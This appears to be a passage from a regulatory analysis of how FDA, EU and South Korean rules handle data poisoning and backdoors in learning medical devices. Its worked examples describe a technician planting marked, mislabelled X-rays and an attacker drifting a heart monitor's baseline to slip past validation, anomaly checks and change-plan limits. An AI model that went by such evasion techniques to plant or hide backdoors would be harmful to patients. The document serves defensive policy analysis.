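Congress added Section 524B, which covers "cyber devices", to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to submissions since 29 March 2023. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device falls into this category if it includes software that its maker validated, installed or authorised, it can connect to the internet, and it has technical features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA counts a device as able to connect to the internet if it has a Bluetooth link, a USB socket or a serial port, even if the company never meant it to go online. The X-ray software qualifies, and a bedside heart monitor with a service port probably does too.

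The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give "a reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
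- supply a software bill of materials.

These duties are binding, and failing to maintain the processes or release the patches is a prohibited act under the same statute.

A company could do all of this and still sell the poisoned X-ray software. The duty to patch begins only when somebody knows about a vulnerability. Even then, the duty is an awkward fit for a poisoned model, because FDA considers a patch that satisfies the statute to be one that "modifies device code", and retraining changes a model's parameters but may leave the code untouched. FDA is unlikely to reject a repaired model on that ground, but the wording suggests that the agency had ordinary software flaws in mind.

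The duty to give reasonable assurance is more promising because it is general. FDA counts update servers and connections to hospital networks among the "related systems", and its list is open-ended, so the computers and data used for training could plausibly count too. A reviewer could therefore ask for evidence about training data. But the duties don't mention training data, so a manufacturer might not realise that it needs this evidence.

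### The February 2026 guidance

FDA issued its current, non-binding cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) points out that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. A company that ignores it still takes a risk. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to counter a newly identified threat. If the company couldn't supply adequate data, FDA would probably find the software not equivalent, and the company couldn't sell it by that route.

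FDA recommends that companies submit a threat model, which describes how someone might attack the device and what would stop them, along with a security risk assessment, test reports and system diagrams. One diagram should cover attacks that could harm many patients at once. That diagram should include a poisoned model, because every copy carries the same backdoor. However, FDA's example is a group of bedside monitors that all restart together. A company that followed it would trace network connections but not the source of the X-rays used to train its model.

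FDA's cybersecurity guidance mentions AI once, in a statement that the agency's general security objectives can apply to devices that contain it. The guidance doesn't mention training data or data poisoning. FDA had listed poisoning in a draft a year earlier, but it mainly made administrative updates when it reissued the guidance in February. It used a procedure for minor changes and clarifications (DLA Piper, 2026) and replaced references to its old quality system rules (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026).

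Some of FDA's general advice also applies to poisoning. FDA acknowledges that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity" and recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits. In the heart monitor attack, the false readings ranged from 75 to 85 beats per minute, so all of them would have passed a range check.

FDA also advises against letting a device return to an older software version unless this is absolutely necessary for safety, because attackers can exploit flaws that the newer version fixed. But returning to an older version is often the quickest way to repair a poisoned model. The safety exception probably covers this, and FDA describes a way to authorise a downgrade with a fresh digital signature, but the manufacturer has to build that in in advance.

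FDA's advice on modified devices is a bigger problem for products that learn. When a change requires a new submission, the security evidence that FDA expects depends on whether the change is likely to affect cybersecurity. FDA lists "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity" as an example of one that probably won't. A retrained model fits that description well, so the manufacturer could refer to its existing plan, list the software components and state whether there are any critical vulnerabilities, instead of sending full documentation. Sending less is sensible for many algorithm changes, but poisoned records enter a model during retraining. FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, though this helps only if someone has noticed the poisoning.

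### The draft that names poisoning

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published as a draft on 7 January 2025, is much more specific. Section XII lists seven AI risks that cyber threats could cause or worsen, including data poisoning. Under "model bias", FDA warns that attackers could plant backdoors during training or exploit biased pretrained models. Under "performance drift", it says they could "slightly shift the input data over time", which fairly describes the attack on the heart monitor.

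The documentation FDA wants from manufacturers is less impressive. They should explain how their security testing addresses the model's risks, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. Neither test is likely to find the technician's backdoor. The explanation may be more useful than the tests, because a company would struggle to explain how malformed inputs reveal a poisoned model, and a reviewer could ask for a better answer.

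Under FDA's draft, manufacturers should also describe their data controls. FDA specifies access controls, encryption and the removal of patients' identities, which mostly protect privacy. Measures against poisoning appear later, as examples to "consider". A company could therefore follow the draft closely on data leaks and do little about poisoned data.

Another part of the draft might catch some attacks. FDA wants test results broken down by hospital and by equipment, such as camera brand, and it wants developers kept away from the test data. If an attacker had taught the model to miss tumours in images from one brand of scanner, a breakdown by brand could reveal the attack. The breakdown would miss a backdoor triggered by the technician's mark unless the test set contained marked images.

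FDA had still not finalised the draft in October 2026, almost 21 months after publication, and every page is still marked "Not for Implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. FDA was taking comments on its list of priorities until 30 November.

### Would the suggested controls work?

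Against data poisoning, FDA suggests validating, authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, checking integrity with hashes, and adversarial training.

Validation could be the most useful of these, but that depends on what the company compares the data with. The technician's X-rays would pass a check that each file is readable and has a diagnosis attached, but comparing them with later biopsy results would show that patients recorded as healthy had cancer.

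If biopsy results aren't available, an independent radiologist could recheck a random sample. Suppose the training set has a million X-rays, of which 250 have false labels. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is:

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^n

The radiologist would need to recheck about 12,000 X-rays for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the technician's false labels. If honest staff mislabel 1% of images, that sample would also contain about 120 ordinary mistakes and only about three of the technician's. The manufacturer would not realise that anyone had planted the false labels unless someone noticed the same mark on all three X-rays. A small dataset would take far fewer rechecks. With 250 false labels among 8,134 records, the size of the sepsis predictor's first training set, about 100 would give the same chance.

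A device that learns continuously may have nothing to check new data against before it learns from them. For example, a nurse who takes a patient's pulse an hour later can only discover a false reading after the heart monitor has already learned from it.

Authentication and hashes would miss the technician's images, which were false before anyone signed or hashed them.

Data cleaning and anomaly detection work best against careless attackers. In the blood-test example, these defenses would remove five readings of 70 but accept forty readings of 20. A program that compared X-rays with one another might detect 250 identical marks, though a trigger made of ordinary features would be harder to spot. In a product that keeps learning, an attacker can also retrain the anomaly detector, as the attack on the heart monitor did with its 5-beat window.

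Adversarial training is a strange choice, because it is mainly a defence against evasion. A program alters each training input slightly, looking for the alteration that most confuses the model, and the model learns to give the original label anyway. In the notation used earlier, it looks for:

the θ that minimises the sum of max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) over every record (x, y)

Here δ is a small alteration, and "max" selects the most damaging one. The label y doesn't change, so a false label stays false.

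Adversarial training can make a backdoor stronger. In the blood-test example, a marked record's score is its reading plus w, and a score below 15 counts as healthy. Training on a marked record with a reading of 20 and a false "healthy" label therefore pushes w below −5. If adversarial training also includes readings up to 1 higher, the classifier must label a marked reading of 21 healthy too, which pushes w below −6.

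Adversarial training works better if the program can also add the trigger mark to clean records. The classifier would then see many diseased patients with both the mark and the correct label, which would contradict the poisoned records. Adversarial training could therefore weaken a backdoor if the alterations it tries happen to include the trigger. FDA warns that adversarial training may reduce a model's accuracy, but only in its advice on evasion.

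FDA separately lists defences against forged data that introduces bias or overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. The first is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. A number, ε, sets the strength of this protection, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Adding k records can multiply the probability of any outcome, such as a model that misses marked tumours, by at most e^(kε). With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 times for one record, but for 250 records it is so large that it guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.01, 250 records could raise a 1% chance to at most about 12%, but so much noise could badly damage the model's accuracy. FDA asks manufacturers to explain this trade-off.

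The list also includes secure multi-party computation, which, like secure aggregation, keeps each hospital's data private but can hide a dishonest hospital's contribution. Watermarking helps a company prove that it owns a model, but it doesn't show whether the training data is true. Continuous performance monitoring, the last suggestion specific to models, would probably reveal general damage but not a rarely used backdoor.

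### What reviewers already ask

The draft seems to be having an effect before FDA finishes it. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some companies were surprised to get detailed questions about products whose only connection was a USB port.

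The note gives no figures and omits what FDA accepted as an answer and whether a poor answer ever stopped a device. The firm also has an interest in persuading manufacturers that they need advice. But the note is direct evidence against the claim that American reviewers overlook poisoning altogether.

In *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, Jung and Son compare ten laws and guidance documents from the United States, the EU and South Korea. They say that in all three jurisdictions, companies have to follow the relevant guidance in practice to get a device authorised. Jung has prepared submissions in all three.

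Hogan Lovells links the new questions partly to AAMI CR515:2025, a report on security threats specific to machine-learning devices. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which publishes medical technology standards, produced the report, and FDA has formally recognised it. According to Hogan Lovells, the report describes 15 types of threat, including data poisoning, model poisoning, backdoors and compromised third-party components.

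CR515 partly fills the gap in the February guidance. In that guidance, FDA recommends a security risk report like the one described in SW96, another AAMI standard, and CR515 adds advice on machine learning to SW96. A manufacturer that goes from the guidance to SW96 and then to CR515 will find poisoning discussed. It would then have to consider someone like the technician in its threat model and say what it had done about the risk. A threat model is useful for analyzing what could happen, but even a thorough one doesn't show whether somebody has already poisoned the model.

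### How a safety file can leave out an attacker

Device makers generally manage safety risks under an international standard, ISO 14971. They list hazards, work out how each could hurt someone, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They then reduce any risk that is too high and record their reasoning in a risk file.

Jung and Son argue that this process can lead a team to overlook security threats. If the team sees no path from a threat to patient injury or unacceptable performance, it may give the threat low priority, and the problem may become visible only after sale. Their argument is convincing for stolen records or an attack that locks a hospital's image archive, but less so for poisoning, because a competent team would see that a missed tumour is an injury to the patient.

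The estimate of likelihood is more of a problem. Suppose the team lists "wrong diagnosis in a training record" as a hazard. Past audits show that about one record in 4,000, or 250 in a million, wrongly describes a patient with a tumour as healthy. Errors that rare and scattered should barely affect the model, so the team accepts the risk. The technician also supplies 250 wrong diagnoses, but puts the same mark on each of those images. If such a mark appears by chance on one X-ray in a thousand, the probability that 250 accidental errors would all have it is 1 in 1,000^250. The team's estimate is correct for accidents but does not account for a person who chooses which records to falsify.

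In its February guidance, FDA says that past data can't show how likely an attack is, and it recommends a separate security assessment based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The technician's attack should rate as serious by that measure, since it needs only an ordinary login and simple image editing. Someone still has to think of the attack before it can be assessed, and a list such as CR515 can help with that.

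Regulators sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In June 2019, the FDA and Medtronic warned that someone nearby could wirelessly change the settings of certain MiniMed insulin pumps, and they recommended replacing older ones. Jung and Son note that nobody had confirmed any harm to a patient. But the warning was based on a known flaw in named models, not just a suspicion.

### Europe and South Korea

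The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers cybersecurity in its general safety requirements, in Annex I, rather than in a separate chapter. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and must set minimum IT security measures. Outside assessors called notified bodies check higher-risk devices, while makers of ordinary devices in the lowest class can declare compliance themselves.

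The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, MDCG 2019-16, explains how to meet these requirements. It treats security as part of safety risk and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Jung and Son say manufacturers are therefore expected to build security into their ISO 14971 risk management process. Doing so introduces the problem with likelihood, unless the team makes a separate allowance for deliberate attacks.

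The term "state of the art" gives a European assessor some discretion. Researchers have published poisoning attacks on medical images, so a notified body could reasonably argue that a modern imaging product needs protection against them. But a manufacturer could answer that the device rules don't state this requirement. In their comparison of premarket security requirements, Jung and Son describe only FDA's unfinished draft as naming data poisoning. The EU's AI Act also names it, but they treat that law as background.

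South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety uses a checklist that requires applicants to show how their device handles user identification, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, response to events and availability, or justify leaving an item out. The ministry took most of these items from international documents, including standards for industrial control systems. For AI devices, it introduces the term "AI security" but tells applicants only to add requirements or choose suitable ones from the same list. The X-ray software could probably satisfy every item.

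The ministry's January 2025 guideline on generative AI comes closer. It lists incorrect data, data drift and "adaptive system behavior" among the hazards, and recommends that manufacturers identify threats specific to the technology. However, it again uses ISO 14971 as its framework, and a company could treat incorrect data as honest mistakes. The guideline also wouldn't cover the X-ray software, because that software isn't generative AI.

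Korea's Digital Medical Products Act requires companies to report "electronic intrusion", which covers acts that affect a device's safety or performance through methods such as hacking, viruses and denial-of-service attacks. The United States and the EU have no equivalent duty specific to devices, and their device reporting systems cover a security incident only if it meets a test based on patient harm. It is unclear whether Korea's rule would cover a technician who uploaded false records with a valid login. If it did, the manufacturer would have to tell the ministry, healthcare providers and users, and these notices could alert other companies that had trained their models on images from the same hospital.

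## The European Union's legal duty to resist poisoning

It is unclear whether the EU's device rules require the maker of the X-ray software to protect it from poisoning. The AI Act is much clearer, because Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks and lists data poisoning as one of them. But for medical devices this duty starts only in August 2028, and a product already on sale by then may never have to meet it.

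### Systems that "continue to learn"

Article 15(1) sets the general rule that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life cycle. Article 15(4) covers robustness against errors and faults, and Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks.

The clause on learning after sale is among the rules on accidents, in Article 15(4). If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must design it so that biased outputs have as little effect as possible on the data it later takes in. The Act calls this effect a feedback loop. The sepsis alarm creates one because its warnings change later patient records.

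A poisoning attack usually starts outside this loop. When an attacker sends false readings to the heart monitor, the monitor's outputs didn't cause them, so the clause probably doesn't apply at first. It may apply once the baseline is more than 5 beats too high, because the monitor then rejects accurate readings and its own error determines what it learns next. A manufacturer that prevented this runaway to satisfy Article 15(4) would also limit the damage from an attacker who controls only part of the data.

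It is also unclear which products "continue to learn". Nolte, Rateike and Finck, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the clause as applying to online (continuous) learning. In offline learning, a developer trains the model on a fixed dataset all at once. The X-ray software is hard to classify because each annual version is an offline model, but the technician's images can still get into next year's version. If the clause covers only online learning, a manufacturer could avoid it by retraining once a year. Nolte and colleagues note that offline systems can also have feedback loops, which providers may still have to address under Article 15(1).

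### Does the duty cover someone with a valid login?

Article 15(5) begins with a general duty. A high-risk system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change what it is used for, what answers it gives or how well it works. The technician had permission to upload X-rays, so a manufacturer could argue that the technician was authorised and the duty doesn't apply.

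Authorisation is probably better read as depending on the act, not the person. The hospital authorised the technician to upload genuine records, not to change how the software diagnoses patients. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, takes a similar view in its guide to Article 15, where it counts insiders with "inadequate functions" as unauthorised third parties and warns that attacks may come from users, "legitimate or not". The legislators wrote of "malicious third parties" instead of unauthorised ones in Recital 76 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). That description fits the technician well, but neither the recital nor the Spanish guide is binding.

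A manufacturer might also argue that the technician exploited no vulnerability, since the software's code has no fault. The Act doesn't define "vulnerability". Nolte and colleagues suggest asking whether a weakness would disappear if fixed, human-written rules replaced the AI model. If so, they would call it an AI-specific vulnerability, which is one kind of system vulnerability. The X-ray software has such a weakness, because false labels can't change a rule that an expert wrote.

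The last part of Article 15(5) is a stronger basis for a duty to resist poisoning. It requires technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data, and it has no condition about authorisation. The words "where appropriate" give some freedom to the maker of a locked model trained once on data from a few vetted hospitals. But a company that retrains on uploads from every customer would struggle to argue that measures against poisoning were inappropriate.

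The Act is harder to apply to a hospital that sends a rigged update to a shared model, because the hospital may not have altered any training data and its update falls outside the Act's narrow definition of model poisoning. AESIA avoids this problem by defining model poisoning more broadly, with federated learning as a typical setting. The Act also requires measures against "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues say has no established meaning in machine learning. They would interpret it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. Plain averaging could reasonably count as such a flaw because it lets one hospital determine the whole shared model.

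### How much resistance is enough?

Article 15(4) requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while Article 15(5) requires it only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the security standard is slightly lower, perhaps because a provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes.

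This reasoning is less convincing for a product that learns from use, because its provider decides whose data to accept and how to check it. The distinction is also hard to apply. If the manufacturer finds 250 tumour X-rays labelled "healthy", it may not know whether the labels are mistakes or part of an attack. The stricter standard would apply to mistakes and the looser one to an attack, so a cautious manufacturer would aim for the stricter.

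Nolte and colleagues explain that the Act allows some remaining risk, as long as it is acceptable given the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the provider doesn't have to prove that its model is free of poison. In practice, the provider would have to show which attacks it considered, what it did about them and why that was enough. But Article 15 sets no figures. If the manufacturer plants 250 marked images in a copy of its training set and the resulting model misses 5% of marked tumours, the article doesn't specify whether that result is acceptable.

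The requirement to perform "consistently" doesn't help much either. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time. A backdoored model could do very well on this measure, since its accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes.

The wording of Article 15 helps manufacturers in one respect, because it applies to the whole system, while most machine-learning research on poisoning focuses on protecting the model. Fixed dose limits like those in the iLet insulin software would therefore count as protection, even if the algorithm had learned something false.

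Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas Article 15(4) also requires organisational ones. The omission is odd because one of the simplest defences against the technician, having a radiologist record the diagnosis, is organisational. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must take organisational measures for security. However, deployers, the Act's term for hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system, must take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

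### Spain's guide to compliance

AESIA published its guide in December 2025, as part of a pilot scheme with companies, and planned to revise it once the EU had amended the Act. One of the guide's examples is a system that records employees' attendance by recognising them. In the example, a malicious user changes the labels on the training data so that the system confuses the user with a colleague. AESIA's table of weaknesses and controls includes several responses to attacks like this.

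One control compares each record's label with those of its nearest neighbours, the records most similar to it. If nine of the ten X-rays most similar to one of the technician's images were labelled "tumour", the technician's "healthy" label would stand out. This check could catch the attack, although it would also flag honest mistakes and borderline cases. It would miss an attacker who left the labels correct.

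For retraining and continuous learning, AESIA suggests a method called "reject on negative impact". The manufacturer trains one model with a new batch of data and one without it, then rejects the batch if it makes the model less accurate. The method should stop a batch as bad as the corrupted records in the sepsis experiment. But if the X-ray software scores 94% both with and without the technician's images, the manufacturer will accept them. A slow attack could also get through, because each batch does so little harm.

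AESIA also recommends statistical tests for outliers, but warns against deleting unusual records before finding out why they are unusual. Otherwise, a company could delete genuine records of its rarest patients along with the poisoned ones.

In its guide, AESIA says the provider's data-security measures also apply to a deployer that does the final training or uses a system that trains continuously. A hospital with monitors that adapt at the bedside might therefore itself have to guard against poisoning, even though it didn't design the learning rule and may be unable to inspect it. The Act makes the provider responsible for compliance with Article 15, so a hospital could reasonably dispute this interpretation.

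### The unfinished European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies, are writing a standard to support Article 15(5). The draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), has separate measures for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and another set for model poisoning. It also has clauses on tests of resistance to poisoning, the events in a system's life that trigger testing, and acceptance criteria. Its definition of data poisoning is broader than the Act's because it includes data that a system looks up while in use.

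The draft still leaves much to the manufacturer's judgment. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the company can choose another and justify the choice in its documentation. CEN-CENELEC also state that the measures can't guarantee protection against every attack. The clause on testing resistance to poisoning takes up less than a page, so it probably doesn't specify how many marked images the X-ray manufacturer's software should withstand.

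DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, published the draft on 15 May 2026 and gave 15 July as the end of the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC announced a temporary shortcut for AI standards in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. This saves time, but a weakness that reviewers find in the poisoning tests could remain in the first edition.

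Following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. In June 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* was still a draft out for enquiry. A companion standard on quality management, CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), was further along. Its formal approval vote closed that month, but its catalogue entry was still labelled "Not Harmonized".

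### Who has to comply, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed Article 15 and the other duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than first planned for those products. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

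According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether standards and other tools were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Manufacturers will therefore have to comply from August 2028 even if the cybersecurity standard is late.

A medical device generally counts as high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside assessor has to check the device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that devices needing this check are usually Class IIa or higher. The X-ray software would qualify, because current rules put most diagnostic software in at least that class. Machinery now follows a separate route under its own regulation.

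Notified bodies that check medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and they can assess only the types of AI for which an authority has designated them. The European Union added a list of these types in July 2026, and one is "AI systems that learn from their environment". An assessor with relevant skills could therefore check a monitor that adapts to its patient, although the list doesn't specify how to test for poisoning.

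### Products already on the market

If the manufacturer sells even one copy of the X-ray software on 1 August 2028, one day before the duties start, the amended Article 111(2) lets it keep selling the same type and model for years without meeting those duties. If it significantly changes the design after the duties start, it loses the exemption and has to comply in full. The ordinary device rules apply throughout.

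An unchanged design is hard to define for a product that learns. Next year's X-ray software might have the same purpose, network structure and training program, but different parameters. If "design" means only the structure and the training method, the new version is still exempt, and the technician's images could enter an exempt product every year. If the parameters are part of the design, a heart monitor changes its design with every reading, and someone would have to decide when the changes became significant. The attack on the monitor moved its baseline by only 0.05 beats at a time, so no single step would count as significant.

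Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change after sale that affects compliance or intended purpose. However, an exempt product never went through an AI Act assessment in which its manufacturer could have planned its retraining.

The exemption might discourage better security. A manufacturer that redesigned its product to screen new data for poison could lose the exemption, while a competitor that still accepted unchecked data could keep it.

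Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the design is. This could cover software sold to public hospitals, if they count as public authorities.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for most software and connected products. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. It excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. It therefore does not cover the X-ray software or the heart monitor, but it could cover the attendance system in the Spanish guide.

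Some companies can use the Cyber Resilience Act to show that they meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 regulation added a paragraph to the AI Act confirming that a high-risk system meets these requirements if it satisfies Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. To do so, the manufacturer has to meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and its declaration of conformity has to cover the protection that Article 15 requires. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also consider data poisoning.

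The maker of the attendance system would therefore still have to address poisoning if it used this route, though it could deal with both laws in one set of documents. Because the route covers only cybersecurity, the maker would also have to address feedback loops under Article 15(4) if the system continued to learn.

### The proposal to move medical devices

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the medical device rules that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly only to products in Section A, so Article 15 would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

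Supporters argue that the present system regulates devices twice. Freyer and colleagues, who include a Philips employee and a lawyer, link the overlap to higher costs and longer reviews. They also cite reports of manufacturers delaying products or considering leaving the EU because of the device rules. A company must meet both sets of requirements, but it doesn't need two separate assessments, because the device assessment covers the AI Act's requirements too. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* that speakers at a conference in Barcelona made a similar case for simpler rules.

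The objection to moving medical devices to Section B is that patients would lose protection. In the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the legislators listed vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks specific to AI, and wrote that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it. This is a good argument on poisoning, because the device rules require information security in general, whereas Article 15 names the attack. The move would remove that explicit duty unless the Commission wrote an equivalent into the device rules.

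As a compromise, the legislators have kept medical devices in Section A for now, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's duties because product law gives equal or better protection. The Council of the EU says in its statement on the new law, *Artificial Intelligence*, that this "effectively addresses" any overlaps. To limit Article 15(5), the Commission would have to decide that a general duty of IT security protects patients at least as well as a specific duty to counter poisoning. It is hard to see how the general duty could do so under the present wording of the device rules.

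The Commission's proposed reform would start medical software in Class I, the lowest class, and move it up only if its purpose is risky enough. This could also reduce the AI Act's reach, because Class I software generally needs no outside assessor and so wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to stay in Class I, because the proposed wording still puts most in Class IIa or above. They also complain that the reform does nothing for devices with open-ended learning, beyond allowing changes that the manufacturer can predict.

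The reform isn't law yet. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on it in December. Parliament's public health committee has backed revisions that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council must also agree, and Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028, if it happens at all. They think lawmakers could still align the reform with the July compromise or revise it heavily. If the move to Section B survives and takes effect before August 2028, Article 15's duty to resist poisoning will never have applied directly to medical devices.

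## Rules for changing and monitoring a model after approval

Each time the maker of the X-ray software releases a retrained version, it changes a medical device. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to FDA, so a company that retrained every month could face twelve reviews a year. Congress and FDA therefore created the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets FDA approve a series of changes in advance. This is practical for a product that keeps learning, but it means FDA may never review the poisoned version.

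### The three parts of a change plan

The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviews them together. FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025. It replaced an edition from December 2024 and kept the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company wants to make, such as retraining on new chest X-rays to find more tumours. The changes have to stay within the device's approved purpose.
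- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets the scores a new version must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

If the company makes a listed change and follows the protocol exactly, it records the change in its own files and doesn't need a new submission. If the new version misses a required score, the company can't release it under the plan. The guidance is non-binding, but a company must follow its plan once FDA has approved it. Brown and Szewczyk warn that departing from an approved plan can put the device in breach of federal law (*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

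FDA may learn about the changes later if the company files a new submission for another reason and summarises what it has done since the last one. But FDA wrote in the December 2024 edition that it doesn't intend to re-review changes made under an approved plan.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA (2025) cleared a change plan for it on 7 November 2025. The plan lets IMVARIA change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function. Each new version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

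Version 2 combines the original network with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 patients with IPF and version 2 found 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without IPF whom the software correctly rules out, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. It is unclear whether hospitals use version 2 yet, since the *Fibresolve* entry in AccessGUDID, the US device database, lists version 1.0 as the one on sale.

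To pass, the new version had to show results that ruled out a fall of more than 10 percentage points from version 1 in both sensitivity and specificity. The results also had to be significantly above fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity.

The fixed floor is stricter than the 10-point margin, which seems generous for a model that starts at 41%. By a rough calculation, a version that missed four of the IPF patients version 1 found, and found no new ones, would pass the comparison with version 1. It would fail the floor test, because 30 of 83 patients is 36.1%, which isn't significantly above 30% in a group this small.

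Neither test is likely to find a backdoor, because the test scans are unlikely to carry the mark that triggers it. The test patients date from 2005 to 2018, so it would be hard for someone who uploads scans today to get them into the test set. IMVARIA trained the new network on the data it had used to develop version 1, so this update didn't learn from the product's use. But the plan allows new training data, and a later version could learn from poisoned scans.

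Comparing a new version with version 1 also assumes that version 1 is clean. Version 2 still contains the original network, and the two versions gave the same answer for 96.7% of patients. If the original network had a backdoor, version 2 might have it too, and the close agreement would look reassuring.

### A poisoned update under an approved plan

Suppose FDA has approved a plan that allows yearly retraining of the X-ray software on customers' images. The company receives the technician's 250 marked X-rays along with the other images. The plan lists retraining on new images as a change, so the company consults its protocol.

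The protocol starts with data. In an appendix to the December 2024 edition, which is final guidance, FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including what controls prevent "malicious addition or deletion of data" meant to affect the model. This describes data poisoning without using the term, and is better evidence that American regulators have thought about these attacks than anything in FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance. However, FDA adds that not every question applies to every device, and the company proposes its own answer. It could propose access controls and hashes, but the technician's images would pass both.

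FDA also asks how the company decides the correct answer for each image (the "reference standard"), and this question might help more. If the plan requires a biopsy result or a fresh reading by independent radiologists, the technician's "healthy" labels should never reach the training set. That requirement would not stop an attacker who leaves the labels correct.

Next, the company tests the retrained model. FDA recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals than the training data. This keeps the technician away from the test set, but it also means that test images are very unlikely to have the technician's mark. The model passes, and the company checks the security of the update, revises the label, files its records and ships the new version to every customer.

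It is debatable whether the company has broken its plan. FDA gives a failure in data management as an example of a possible deviation. But if the company carried out every check it promised and the poisoned data got through anyway, it seems to have followed the plan.

The plan does help with repairs. It can include criteria for going back to an earlier version and cover retraining without the poisoned images. A company that discovered the backdoor could then replace the model without waiting for the new review it might need if it had no plan.

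### Which version should the new one be compared with?

Small permitted losses can add up. Consider a plan for monthly retraining in which each version may lose up to 1% of the previous version's sensitivity. The original finds 95% of tumours, so the first update may find 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%. After twelve updates the figure could be:

95% × 0.99^12 = 84.2%

Every version would have passed, yet the software would now miss about 16 tumours in 100 instead of 5. An attacker who knew the rule could keep each month's change just under the limit, much like the attacker who moved the heart monitor's baseline. Careless retraining could have the same result.

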